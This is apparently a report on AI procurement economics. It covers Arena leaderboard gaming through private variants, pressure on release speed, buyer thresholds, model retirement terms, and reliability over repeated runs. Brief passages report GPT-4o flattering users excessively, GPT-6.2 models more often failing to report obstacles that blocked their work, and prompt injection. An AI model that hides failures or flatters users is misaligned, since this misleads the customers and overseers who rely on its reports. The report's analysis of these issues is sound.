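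Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, confirmed the wider pattern to the Financial Times as he was leaving the company. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun was on bad terms with Meta's management by then, but his account fits what Arena had already established. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved. The Decoder notes that the truth came out almost immediately after release. Llama 4's weights were public, so outsiders could run the released model. With a closed model, they can test only what the developer's servers provide.

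### Answers that voters like

On a vote-based leaderboard, a developer can win votes by changing the tone and formatting of a model's answers. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used Arena's votes and conversations from 2024 and 2025 to estimate which features of an answer make people choose it. Voters preferred a positive tone and strongly disliked negative or tentative answers. Bold text, tables and lists helped most when people wanted information or practical advice.

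Caoui found that answers from OpenAI's and Google's models became more assertive over time, while Anthropic's stayed about the same. OpenAI's answers also became easier to read, and Anthropic's became more complex. These trends don't show that the companies were trying to win votes, since their own customers may have wanted the same changes.

Clear layout helps readers, so a developer that improves it has not necessarily gamed anything. Voters' dislike of tentative answers is more worrying. A reliable model should express doubt when it is likely to be wrong, but a voter who can't check the facts may prefer a confident mistake. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, k would then be positive, meaning that training an AI model to win votes would make it harder to train it to admit uncertainty.

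### The best of many private variants

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under false names and see the results privately. A developer can therefore enter many variants and release only the one with the highest rating. To find out how common this was, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and 16 more on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it.

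Private variants also help explain why the top-ranked model could change so quickly. A Gemini model took the lead on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model took it on 20 November, and another version of Gemini took it back the next day. As Singh and colleagues argue, Google could hardly have developed a new model in that week, so it was probably testing several at once.

Choosing the best of several results raises the score even if all the variants are equally good, because each rating depends partly on which visitors happened to vote. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the highest of ten will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 27 about 2.0. The gain in rating points depends on the size of the standard deviation.

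For a model with n votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation of its score due to luck is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. Variants also differ in how much voters like them. In an example from Singh and colleagues, these differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, which combines with luck to give a total of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points.

| Variants tested | Best result, in standard deviations above average | Expected gain if variants are identical | Expected gain if they truly differ |
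|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 12 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 32 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points | 42 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points | 47 points |

Arena's top models scored so close together in November 2026 that a gain from luck alone could move a model past several rivals.

Singh and colleagues' best-known figure is much higher. A summary in their paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but the paper's more detailed account gives about 50 points from 20 variants. The second figure is easier to believe because it requires the variants' ratings to have a standard deviation of about 27, compared with about 65 for the first.

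They also ran a small experiment on Arena. Two identical copies of one of their models received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is about what one would expect if the ratings of such versions had a standard deviation of 34 points, but a single pair is very little evidence.

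The two columns of gains describe different problems. When the variants are identical, the whole gain is luck and doesn't benefit the customer. When they truly differ, most of the gain reflects a lasting preference among voters. In the example with 27 variants, about 38 of the 42 points would remain after unlimited new votes. But the variant that best pleases Arena's visitors may not be the best at anything else. Developers usually finish with several candidates that are good at different tasks, so choosing by votes can mean rejecting one that does better on a company's documents or code.

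### Arena's reply and its new rules

Arena pointed out in a detailed reply that Singh and colleagues had picked the spread in their simulation arbitrarily, so the 100 points reflected their assumption, not Arena's data. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would disappear as new visitors voted. That is close to the 14 points in the table for identical variants. But Arena's estimate covers only gains from luck. Arena considers any gain from real differences between variants to be good, because "a good benchmark should help people find the best model".

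Arena also objected that the ratings of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who enters many variants is exploiting that margin of error.

On fairness, Arena said that any developer could test as many variants as its system had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, an AI developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after one of their models seemed to appear in too few comparisons. Arena also has an interest in the dispute, because some of the companies it ranks are its customers.

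Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, thought Arena's first responses missed the main point. Willison, a software developer with no model in the ranking, wanted a note beside each top model with the number of variants its maker had tried and their scores.

Arena has since made several changes. Since September 2025, if it tested a model anonymously before release, it has marked the model's rating as preliminary until enough new votes come in. It also gives less weight to very frequent comparisons and removes votes from people with abnormal voting patterns. Each model now has a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks it could hold given the margins of error.

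Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a rating published before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

These rules reduce the gain that comes from luck and prevent a developer from having one model ranked and selling another, but they do little to stop developers from choosing the variants that best suit voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit how many a developer could test at once, for example to three. Under the 2026 policy, developers can still test many variants, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want, so a buyer can't tell whether the top rating came from one attempt or 27.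 Arena also still gives developers conversations from these tests to help them improve their models.

### How few votes decide first place

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, measured how easily a ranking can change. They calculated how much each of 57,477 Arena votes affected the result, then altered the most influential. Reversing three votes, deleting five, or adding nine new ones was enough to put a different model first.

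Manipulating the ranking would be harder than this suggests. Oyarhoseini and colleagues could see every vote and pick the ones that mattered. When they changed votes at random, the overall order hardly moved. Arena has collected about three million votes, many more than this sample. Putting one model ahead of another by more than the margin of error took 13 times as many changes, on average across the study's data sets.

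The same method gave a similar result for basketball, where reversing 15 of nearly 110,000 NBA games was enough to change the top team. The weakness is therefore not limited to AI or Arena. When the top two competitors are almost equal, a few results decide which comes first. A buyer who picks the top model over the second because of such a narrow lead is choosing almost at random, but the top model's developer may still gain customers from the ranking.

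### What scores still predict

Caoui found that voters on Arena, who don't know which models they are comparing, tend to prefer answers from models with high benchmark scores. Models that did well on tests of knowledge were more popular for every kind of question. If developers had raised their scores mainly by fitting models to tests, voters would not have noticed much difference.

Caoui also estimated that improvements in the available models raised the benefit to an average user by 38% to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025. About 61% of the increase came from greater intelligence, which Caoui measures by benchmark scores, reasoning and the length of text a model can handle. Tone, formatting and readability accounted for the rest. For programming, intelligence accounted for 71%. The paper is a preliminary draft about consumers, and companies may value different things.

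Paying customers also choose models with higher scores. Zhang and colleagues measured a strong response to capability on OpenRouter. Their capability scale comes entirely from benchmarks, so this result is also evidence that scores predict use. Willison reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has proposed ranking models by their use on OpenRouter, because the companies there have real work to do, run their own private tests and lose money if they choose badly. Willison adds that one very large customer could distort such a ranking by switching models.

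Usage alone could be misleading, because some buyers choose a model after seeing its score, and the score would then predict sales even if it measured nothing. Caoui's voters can't have been influenced this way. In both sources, capability matters particularly for programming. It was the most capability-sensitive of the uses that Zhang and colleagues measured separately, and in Caoui's estimates, intelligence explained an especially large part of the benefit for programmers.

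Benchmark scores can separate strong models from weak ones and still often put the best few in the wrong order. As an invented example, suppose the true abilities of all models on sale have a standard deviation of 1, and tuning and luck add errors to their scores with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between score and ability is then 1/√(1 + 0.2²), or about 0.98. If true ability among the top few models has a standard deviation of only 0.1 and the errors are the same size, the correlation among those models falls to 0.1/√(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.45.

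Caoui found that models with higher coding scores were more popular for programming and mathematics but less popular for writing, casual conversation and finding information. Developers may have neglected those other uses while they worked on coding, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict, or the models may have differed in some other way.

There is much less evidence on reliability. A voter on Arena usually judges one answer to one question, which cannot show how often the model would get the same task right on repeated tries. Usage data reflect reliability only indirectly, when customers leave after too many failures. Scores could therefore predict both votes and sales while developers did less of the work on consistency that buyers cannot see.

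## How much of the pressure comes from buyers, and what one buyer can change

The risk of losing sales gives developers one reason to release models quickly, but investors, rivalry between countries, consumer apps, competition for researchers and the use of AI in research could all produce the same pace. Although these causes often act together, each should leave some signs of its own.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see if it set the pace |
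|---|---|
| Buyer demand | Developers lose business soon after falling behind, and hurry most where customers care most about capability |
| Investors | Releases bunch before funding rounds and share sales, and developers with few customers move just as fast |
| Rivalry between states | The pace changes after foreign advances or government action, and developers push ahead even with models they do not sell |
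| Consumer products | Developers that sell mainly to the public speed up as much as those that sell to companies |
| Recruitment | Researchers leave developers that slow down |
| Research done by AI | Capability grows faster even when buyers' habits stay the same |

### Signs of buyer demand

In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration document a company needs before it can sell shares to the US public. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. This figure includes revenue from the large companies that the OpenRouter records leave out. However, it also includes revenue from customers who moved from one Claude model to the next without considering another supplier.

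Anthropic's growth also slowed when its models compared badly with those of rivals. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) puts revenue at about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue then rose to $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) links the slowdown, from 144% growth to 45%, to users' dislike of several Opus versions and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Buyer demand would produce such a slowdown, but hardly any company could keep growing by 144% a quarter, and Mowshowitz adds that some people blame the season.

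Anthropic acknowledges the connection between sales and speed. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company told investors its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that capabilities could "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Companies list risks in IPO documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the admission shows that Anthropic takes the problem seriously but not how often it affects a release.

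Release dates also hint that Anthropic times its launches in response to rivals. It released eight frontier versions in the main period that Zhang and colleagues studied, at a median of one week after a rival's release. Rivals released 22 in about 116 weeks, so random timing would give a typical gap of three or four weeks. A frontier model takes more than a week to build, so if the pattern isn't chance, Anthropic had models nearly ready and chose when to launch them. It could have done so to keep customers, but also to impress investors.

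### Developers and uses compared

About 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, while OpenAI earns most of its money from consumers, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. If business buyers set the pace of releases, Anthropic should have sped up much more than OpenAI. In Segreto's data, Anthropic shortened its average release interval by 75% between 2024 and 2026, and OpenAI by 66%. This small difference suggests that something common to both companies matters more than their mix of customers. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also competes for business customers and uses the same models for both groups.

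Differences between uses are clearer. Zhang and colleagues also tracked 277 applications on OpenRouter. In coding applications, a frontier version lost about 9% of its share each week, compared with 4% in role-play and creative writing. Correcting for versions that drop out of an application's published top ten narrows the gap to about 5% versus 3%. Demirer and colleagues found that role-play and translation mostly rely on much less capable models.

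Customers who care little about capability still get new models at the pace programmers want, because developers build general-purpose models for everyone. They also spend less than programmers. Companies on Anthropic's business plan pay under $75 a month on average for each employee who doesn't write code, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. A better test of buyers' influence would compare how often new models come out at companies that make only translation or role-play models and at coding specialists, but nobody seems to have done this.

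### Investors and recruits

Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was only $41 million, so investors must have paid for most of its early work. According to Huxiu, it has since promised to spend more than $530 billion on computing over eight to ten years. Mills notes that some of those agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use quickly. Anthropic would therefore struggle to pay its bills if it fell behind its competitors for long.

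Much of this pressure still depends on customers. Investors want growth, which has to come from sales. If buyers paid more for well-tested models, investors would have a reason to favour testing too.

Anthropic has also limited its shareholders' power. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust with no financial stake will choose most of the board. Other shareholders could not force faster releases by voting, though they could sell their shares. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that public investors will push the company to make its coding tool cheaper to run rather than more capable.

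Five weeks after Anthropic's filing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment and was not responding to a particular incident. The delay costs little in current sales, since the model was not close to release. Still, a company whose investors were pushing it to move as fast as possible would be unlikely to announce a delay in the middle of a share sale.

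Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment. If many of them leave for faster companies, that will be evidence that recruitment drives the pace. For now there is very little evidence. One commenter in the forum discussion *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* lists attracting the best researchers among the reasons not to pause alone, but admits to speculating. Some researchers want their employers to slow down, so caution might attract some people as well as drive others away. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names Leo Gao of OpenAI among the signers of the petition "Pacing the Frontier".

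### Rival states and faster research

Rivalry between countries better explains why developers refuse to pause than why they release models every month. Anthropic has argued that a meaningful pause would need leading labs in several countries to agree, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. But a country can stay ahead with a model that is still in testing and not yet on sale. The best open-weight models are about four months behind, so four more weeks of testing would not give up the lead. Rivalry affects release dates more directly when it leads a government to set a purchasing rule, such as the US Department of War's 30-day target.

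OpenAI also presents safety as part of the contest. Lehane writes that the United States cannot win on capability alone, because people will not adopt technology they don't trust. OpenAI has an interest in saying so while it asks Congress for national rules, but the argument shows that rivalry doesn't have to lead to less testing.

Developers' use of their own models is probably a larger cause of the acceleration. Anthropic says its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly carry out its research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Lehane says OpenAI's agents can do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. In Zhang and colleagues' release model, doubling the speed of research would halve the interval between releases if developers still waited for the same improvement, even with no change in buyers. In the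 full model, developers would wait for a somewhat bigger improvement, so the interval would shrink by less than half. This would help explain why releases kept speeding up when buyers had not become keener on capability.

### What developers say about their pace

Developers usually blame each other for the pace of releases. In a statement quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Anthropic said it expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer might prefer a slower race but each does better by hurrying, whatever the others do. That could be true whether they are competing for customers, investment or national advantage. The explanation is also convenient for developers, because it lets each one blame its own speed on the others.

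Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as confirming that Anthropic will not slow down alone. But Anthropic's pretraining delay did not depend on its rivals, and Amodei says the company held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). Developers evidently have more freedom to slow down than they sometimes suggest.

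Buyers probably do much to make late releases expensive for developers, even if they did not cause most of the recent acceleration. If buyers changed how they purchase, developers could therefore afford to test for four more weeks, even if the longer release intervals of 2024 did not return. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes.

### The case for and against a single order

A company may accept that buyers matter as a group and still think its own order is too small to change anything. Anthropic has about 11,900 customers that each spend more than $100,000, and it will not redesign its testing over one customer's complaint.

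The philosopher Shelly Kagan answered a similar objection about buying meat in a 2011 paper, *Do I Make a Difference?* If a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25, most people who stop buying chicken have no effect, but one in 25 prevents the order of a whole crate. A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of saving 25 chickens, which is an expected effect of one chicken.

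In *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (2019), Mark Budolfson argued that the expected effect of one purchase can be far below the average effect, because many real supply chains have waste and spare stock that absorb small changes in demand. In one of his examples, a man prints 20,000 T-shirts a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if sales passed 18,000. He makes at least one shirt for every shirt he sells, but an extra sale has almost no chance of changing how many he prints.

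Kagan and Budolfson agree that an unlikely effect can still matter if it is large enough, but they disagree about how likely it is. Kagan's calculation holds when a buyer could be anywhere in relation to the threshold, while Budolfson's objection applies when the buyer has good reason to think it is far away.

### An illustration with a threshold

As an illustration, suppose a developer has sales of 100 and would lose 21 of them by testing for four more weeks. The 21 is the estimate for a new programming model on OpenRouter. Suppose also that some buyers, who account for r of the 100, refuse any model that hasn't had the extra testing. The developer sells 79 if it does the tests and 100 − r if it doesn't, so it sells more by testing when r is more than 21.

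If the refusing buyers would wait for the tested model, the 21% loss applies only to the developer's other sales. With the tests, the developer then sells r + 0.79 × (100 − r), and the threshold falls to about 17.

The first developer to comply may gain even more, because it can win refusing buyers from its rivals. Suppose there are three equal developers, and the refusing buyers buy nothing until a developer complies, then split their spending equally among all the developers that do.

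| Developers already doing the tests | Share of all spending that must refuse before the next one gains by joining |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| One | 12.3% |
| Two | 17.4% |

A fairly small group of buyers could therefore make one tested model available to buy, even if it could not change the whole market. The later thresholds are probably somewhat higher than the table shows, because it leaves out the sales a developer gains while its rivals are delayed.

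The result doesn't hold if no supplier complies. Buyers who refuse every new model have to go without one, while their competitors may be using one. The buyers will probably give in, and if each developer expects that to happen within a few months, none has a reason to add the tests.

Waivers weaken the rule in a similar way. If buyers with 30% of spending adopt it but waive it for 40% of their purchases, only 18% of spending depends on the tests, and the developer is better off skipping them. If buyers waive the rule for half of their purchases, those with 42% of spending have to adopt it before testing pays.

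The 21% loss assumes that a late model starts with a smaller share and suffers no other harm. If rivals use the four weeks to sign customers to long contracts, the loss might be 35%, which would raise the basic threshold to 35%. Even if the developer does the tests, many of the customers it loses to rivals will be using a less tested model, which reduces the safety benefit.

### A small firm and a government department

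The same example shows how much a buyer's size matters. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $67 billion a year. Suppose a small firm spends $100,000 a year with it and a government department spends $500 million. Each thinks the other buyers who will refuse untested models could account for anywhere from 10% to 30% of spending, with every share in that range equally likely. The threshold is 21%.

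| | Small firm | Government department |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the developer's revenue | 0.00015% | 0.74% |
| Chance that its refusal is decisive | 1 in 134,000 | 1 in 27 |
| Expected extra testing | 18 seconds | 25 hours |

These results support Kagan. Buyers with 21% of spending would together gain four weeks of testing, and the firm's proportional share of that is 17 seconds, almost the same as its expected effect of 18 seconds. Though brief, the extra testing would protect everyone who uses the model. Waiting for a tested model also costs the firm little compared with the department. If the rule is worthwhile for the department, it is roughly as worthwhile for the firm per dollar spent, apart from fixed costs such as legal advice.

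The expected effect depends mostly on the assumption about other buyers. If both buyers know that the others who refuse make up only 2% of spending, neither has any chance of reaching 21%, and the expected effect is zero for both. This is Budolfson's case, and it is probably closer to today's market, since no survey has found many buyers who refuse models for lack of testing. A developer that is short of computing power may also lose no revenue when one customer buys less, because it can sell the freed capacity to another. According to Mills, Anthropic has admitted that it underestimated how much computing it would need.

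But testing may not have a single threshold. A developer could add a tester, test for another week or write a fuller report, and each would take less pressure than a four-week delay. The more small steps there are, the more likely even a modest buyer is to be close to triggering one.

A department also has influence beyond its own spending, because other agencies and contractors can copy a published rule. For the department to reach 21%, those followers would together need to spend about 27 times as much as it does. That is a lot, but a government could achieve it, unlike a small firm.

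The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms shows the limits of a large buyer's power over one supplier. Anthropic went to court instead of giving way, even though President Trump said in February 2026 that he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic won in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the department's supply-chain designation in September, Nolan reports. Meanwhile, the company's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters. Either the lost federal business was too small to change its mind, or the principle mattered more. Four weeks of testing would be much easier for Anthropic to concede, especially since it says it wants to move more carefully.

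### Causing the pressure and being to blame for it

A buyer can help cause the pressure for rapid releases without being to blame for it. A hospital that adopts each new model because the model makes fewer mistakes adds to the demand for speed. If that hospital alone refused to adopt new models, developers would not spend more time testing, and its patients would get worse care. The likely effect on testing therefore gives the hospital little reason to refuse.

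That excuse is weaker for buyers with more influence. A department whose rule many others would copy has a stronger reason to consider what the rule rewards, and a small firm has a stronger reason to join a group near the threshold than to act alone. Buyers' demand doesn't excuse the developers either, since they decide how long to test and can see far more of the results than their customers.

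## Buying for stability and reliability

Buyers who want to reward something other than rank and novelty could start with stability and reliability, which affect their own costs. A model is stable if it keeps behaving the same way until the customer chooses to change it, and reliable if it succeeds consistently when given the same or similar tasks.

### What replacing a model costs

In 2024, most large companies designed their software so they could easily swap one model for another. When Wang and colleagues interviewed buyers again in 2025, swapping had become harder, mainly because companies were giving models longer tasks.

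Much of the work goes into prompts, the written instructions companies give a model. One executive said that "all the prompts have been tuned for OpenAI". Companies also build guardrails, such as a check that stops a chatbot from promising a refund it can't give. They design these guardrails around mistakes they have seen, and a new model may make different ones.

The company then has to repeat its quality checks, which the same executive said were "not super easy" for agents. An agent can reach the right result in many ways, so testers often have to review its steps as well as its final answer.

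The steps of an agent's work also depend on one another, so a drop in reliability too small to notice in any single step can make the whole job fail much more often. If a job has 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 82% of the time. If a new version succeeds at each step 98% of the time, that falls to about 67%.

Companies that fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) can lose that work entirely. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model they are based on. Wang and colleagues found that fewer companies now think fine-tuning is worth the expense, partly because prompts are easier to move to another model.

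The cost of migrating to a new version matters less to customers who spend more on the model. Wang and colleagues don't estimate this cost, but as an illustration, a migration might cost $40,000 in staff time and test runs, and the new version's advantages might be worth 10% of the customer's spending on the model. A company that spends $1 million a month would recover the cost in 12 days. One that spends $10,000 a month would need 40 months, and the supplier will probably have retired the version by then. Zhang and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the fast turnover in programming, where the largest customers are coding agents that process trillions of tokens a week.

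### How long a version stays on sale

Zhang and colleagues collected the retirement dates of 141 model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Developers announced a version's retirement a median of 11 months after its release and stopped serving it after a median of 16. The median was 18 months at OpenAI, 16 at Anthropic, 11 at Mistral and 10 at Google.

Most customers on OpenRouter leave a model version long before its retirement is announced. By the time of the announcement, the median version had only 2.5% of its peak revenue share, so retirement explains little of the rush to new versions there. It mainly affects customers who would have preferred to stay, probably including many large companies.

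The table compares four suppliers' written terms, taken from OpenAI's list of retirements, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Microsoft's terms as of May 2026 and AWS's *Model lifecycle*. The AWS terms cover models that Amazon's cloud business has launched since 7 September 2026.

| Supplier | Minimum notice | How long a version stays | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | No stated minimum | Requests fail |
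| Anthropic | 60 days | Tentatively, at least a year | Requests fail |
| Microsoft | 60 days | 18 months, or 12 for some developers' models | Automatic upgrade on standard plans, unless the customer has refused it |
| AWS | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Until a date given for the model, if there is one | Requests fail |

OpenAI has the longest standard notice period before shutting down a model, six months, but it can shorten this for safety or legal reasons. In October 2026 it gave customers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months, without saying why in the notice. Some customers can pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown.

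Anthropic gave users 60 to 62 days in each of the five retirement notices it issued in 2026. Users of some earlier models had longer, including 189 days for Claude 3 Opus. The company says it retires models to make room for new ones, and admits that this harms users who value a particular version. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models available to the public.

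AWS used to keep every model available for at least 12 months, according to its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. AWS now sets terms for each model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, has no minimum period on AWS, so a customer has to check the terms of the model it plans to use.

Microsoft offers the most predictable schedule, since customers know a model's retirement date from the day it launches. But it grants no extensions. It names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers move. Its government clouds usually carry one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new one arrives. An agency that needs two months to retest its software would have to do much of that work somewhere else.

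Google has recently given developers much less time. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 at an introductory price set to last until the end of the year. On 8 October, 56 days after the release, Google announced that it was sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, reports that Google did the same with a frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon. That model went on general sale on 13 October, and on 1 December Google gave customers 14 days' notice that it would send their requests to Gemini 4 Carbon.

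### One name, different behaviour

If nobody has read the notice, Google's rerouting is better than an error message because it keeps the customer's software running. But the software can request one model and get another. Google warned that Carbon may do more reasoning than Argon on complex tasks, which can make answers slower and more expensive. A customer who missed the notice might not discover the change until the bill arrives.

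Some model names are designed to point to different versions over time. Google switched "gemini-flash-latest" to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Such names are convenient for experiments, but a company that has tested its software on one version should use that version's own name.

Developers can also change a chatbot without giving it a new name. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, and the company reversed it within days. VentureBeat reports that the episode disrupted companies that had built standard procedures around the model.

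Open-weight models add to the problem because dozens of companies may sell access to a model under the same name, and their services differ. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), Li, He and colleagues studied these services in the last quarter of 2025, using records from AI Ping, a Chinese service that directs customers' requests to different hosts. Most hosts charged within 5% of the official price for popular models, but they differed widely in speed and in how much text a model could handle at once, so a contract that one host can process may be too long for another.

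Hosts also handled failures differently. Some returned an empty answer with a code meaning success, so the customer's software could not detect the failure. Slow responses made up less than 0.3% of requests at some hosts and almost 5% at others. Several models also became quicker to respond over the three months, so even an accurate comparison of hosts can go out of date.

Li and colleagues did not test whether the hosts' answers were equally good. They note that a host may compress the weights to save money, or add its own safety filters, without changing the model's name. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe that hosts differ. Their evidence on speed and errors is still useful because both are easy to measure and buyers can check them.

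They also found that customers kept using older versions after newer ones came out. They suggest that a version becomes a safe default once it has passed a company's own tests, though their data cannot confirm that this is why.

### Reliability over repeated trials

A leaderboard usually shows a model's average success rate, but a company that uses a model for payroll every week needs to know how likely the model is to succeed every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of k successes in a row is p^k. For a model with a 90% success rate, the chance of eight successes in a row is only 43%.

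| Success on one attempt | Eight in a row | Twenty in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 1% |
| 90% | 43% | 12% |
| 95% | 66% | 36% |
| 99% | 92% | 82% |

The 43% figure holds only if the model is equally likely to solve every task. If it always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest, it succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of them. The buyer has to run the tasks repeatedly to find out where a model falls between 43% and 90%.

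Testers can estimate a model's chance of succeeding in all of eight runs even if they run each task more than eight times. Suppose the model succeeds in nine of ten runs. There are 45 ways to pick eight of the ten, and nine of them leave out the failure, so the estimated chance is 9/45, or 20%. That figure is very rough for one task, but the average over many tasks is a sound estimate.

A new version can have a higher average score and still be worse for a buyer who needs consistency. In a hypothetical example, the old version solves 60 of 100 tasks every time and never solves the other 40, while the new one solves each of the 100 tasks 75% of the time. The new version's average is higher, at 75% against 60%. But if each task is run eight times, the new version solves only about 10% of the tasks on every run, compared with 60% for the old one.

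The new version would still be better for some work. A programmer who can run a quick check and try again would get a correct result within two attempts on 94% of the tasks. Consistency matters most where mistakes are hard to spot or impossible to undo, as with a payment or an email to a customer.

Reliability also improves at a different rate from the average success rate. If a model is equally good at all tasks, raising its success rate from 50% to 60% increases its chance of eight successes in a row from 0.4% to only 1.7%, while going from 90% to 95% increases it from 43% to 66%. The chance of eight successes rises more slowly than the average until the average reaches about 74%, and faster after that. Customers who use models for the hardest jobs could therefore see scores climb for a year before they can leave an agent to work alone.

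VentureBeat argues that companies already pay for consistency. It attributes Anthropic's lead among business customers to the predictability of its models and contrasts this with OpenAI, which released GPT-5.2 only a month after GPT-5.1. The evidence is thin, because the market-share figures come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and the main support for the claim about consistency is one executive's posts about GPT-5.2's writing style.

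Other facts fit the argument poorly. Anthropic's customers moved to its newest models faster than OpenAI's did, which is odd if they chose Anthropic for stability. Anthropic also gives much less notice before retiring a model than OpenAI, whose standard is six months.

Buyers may still reward reliability without naming it. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a developer's more capable versions are also more reliable, their estimate of capability-sensitivity includes some of the reward for reliability. They cannot separate the two effects with their data. If reliability accounts for much of the estimate, developers already have a commercial reason to work on it, but only to the extent that customers can discover how reliable a model is after they buy.

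### What a new version can make worse

OpenAI reported a decline of this kind when it introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. In two of its tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. However, they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had.

Failing to report an obstacle can do more harm than failing openly, because the customer may believe the job is finished. In a hypothetical example, an old version of a model might fail at 5% of jobs and leave one in five of those failures unreported, so that 1% of all jobs go wrong without anyone knowing. If a new version fails at only 4% of jobs but leaves two in five failures unreported, it would have a higher benchmark score but cause more trouble, because unnoticed failures would rise to 1.6% of all jobs.

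OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, greatly reduced the omissions. Customers who use the models in their own software may have to write and test similar instructions. They could do so before upgrading only because OpenAI published the result.

### The case for upgrading

Staying on an old version also has risks, because newer models often have better safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, for example, refused far more prohibited hacking requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models may also better resist attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping an agent will obey them. When Google let Gemini 3.5 Flash operate a web browser in June 2026, it added a system to detect such attacks.

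A developer can put new filters around an old model, but repairing the model itself means changing its weights, which gives the customer a different version. Attackers also have more time to learn the weaknesses of a model that stays in use for years. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model early if it has a security problem, and a buyer would be unwise to ask for a contract that prevents this.

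For many customers, reliability is a reason to upgrade. If a new version raises the success rate on every task from 90% to 95%, a company that keeps the old version for stability will have twice as many failures as it would with the new one.

Old versions also become poor value. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 71% a year. Nearly all of this decline comes from new models, so a customer who stays on an old version usually keeps paying the old price.

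Customers should therefore be able to upgrade when their own tests show it is worthwhile. A hospital might replace a model within days to fix a security fault but wait six months to adopt a version that only writes better summaries.

### Contract terms that reward stability

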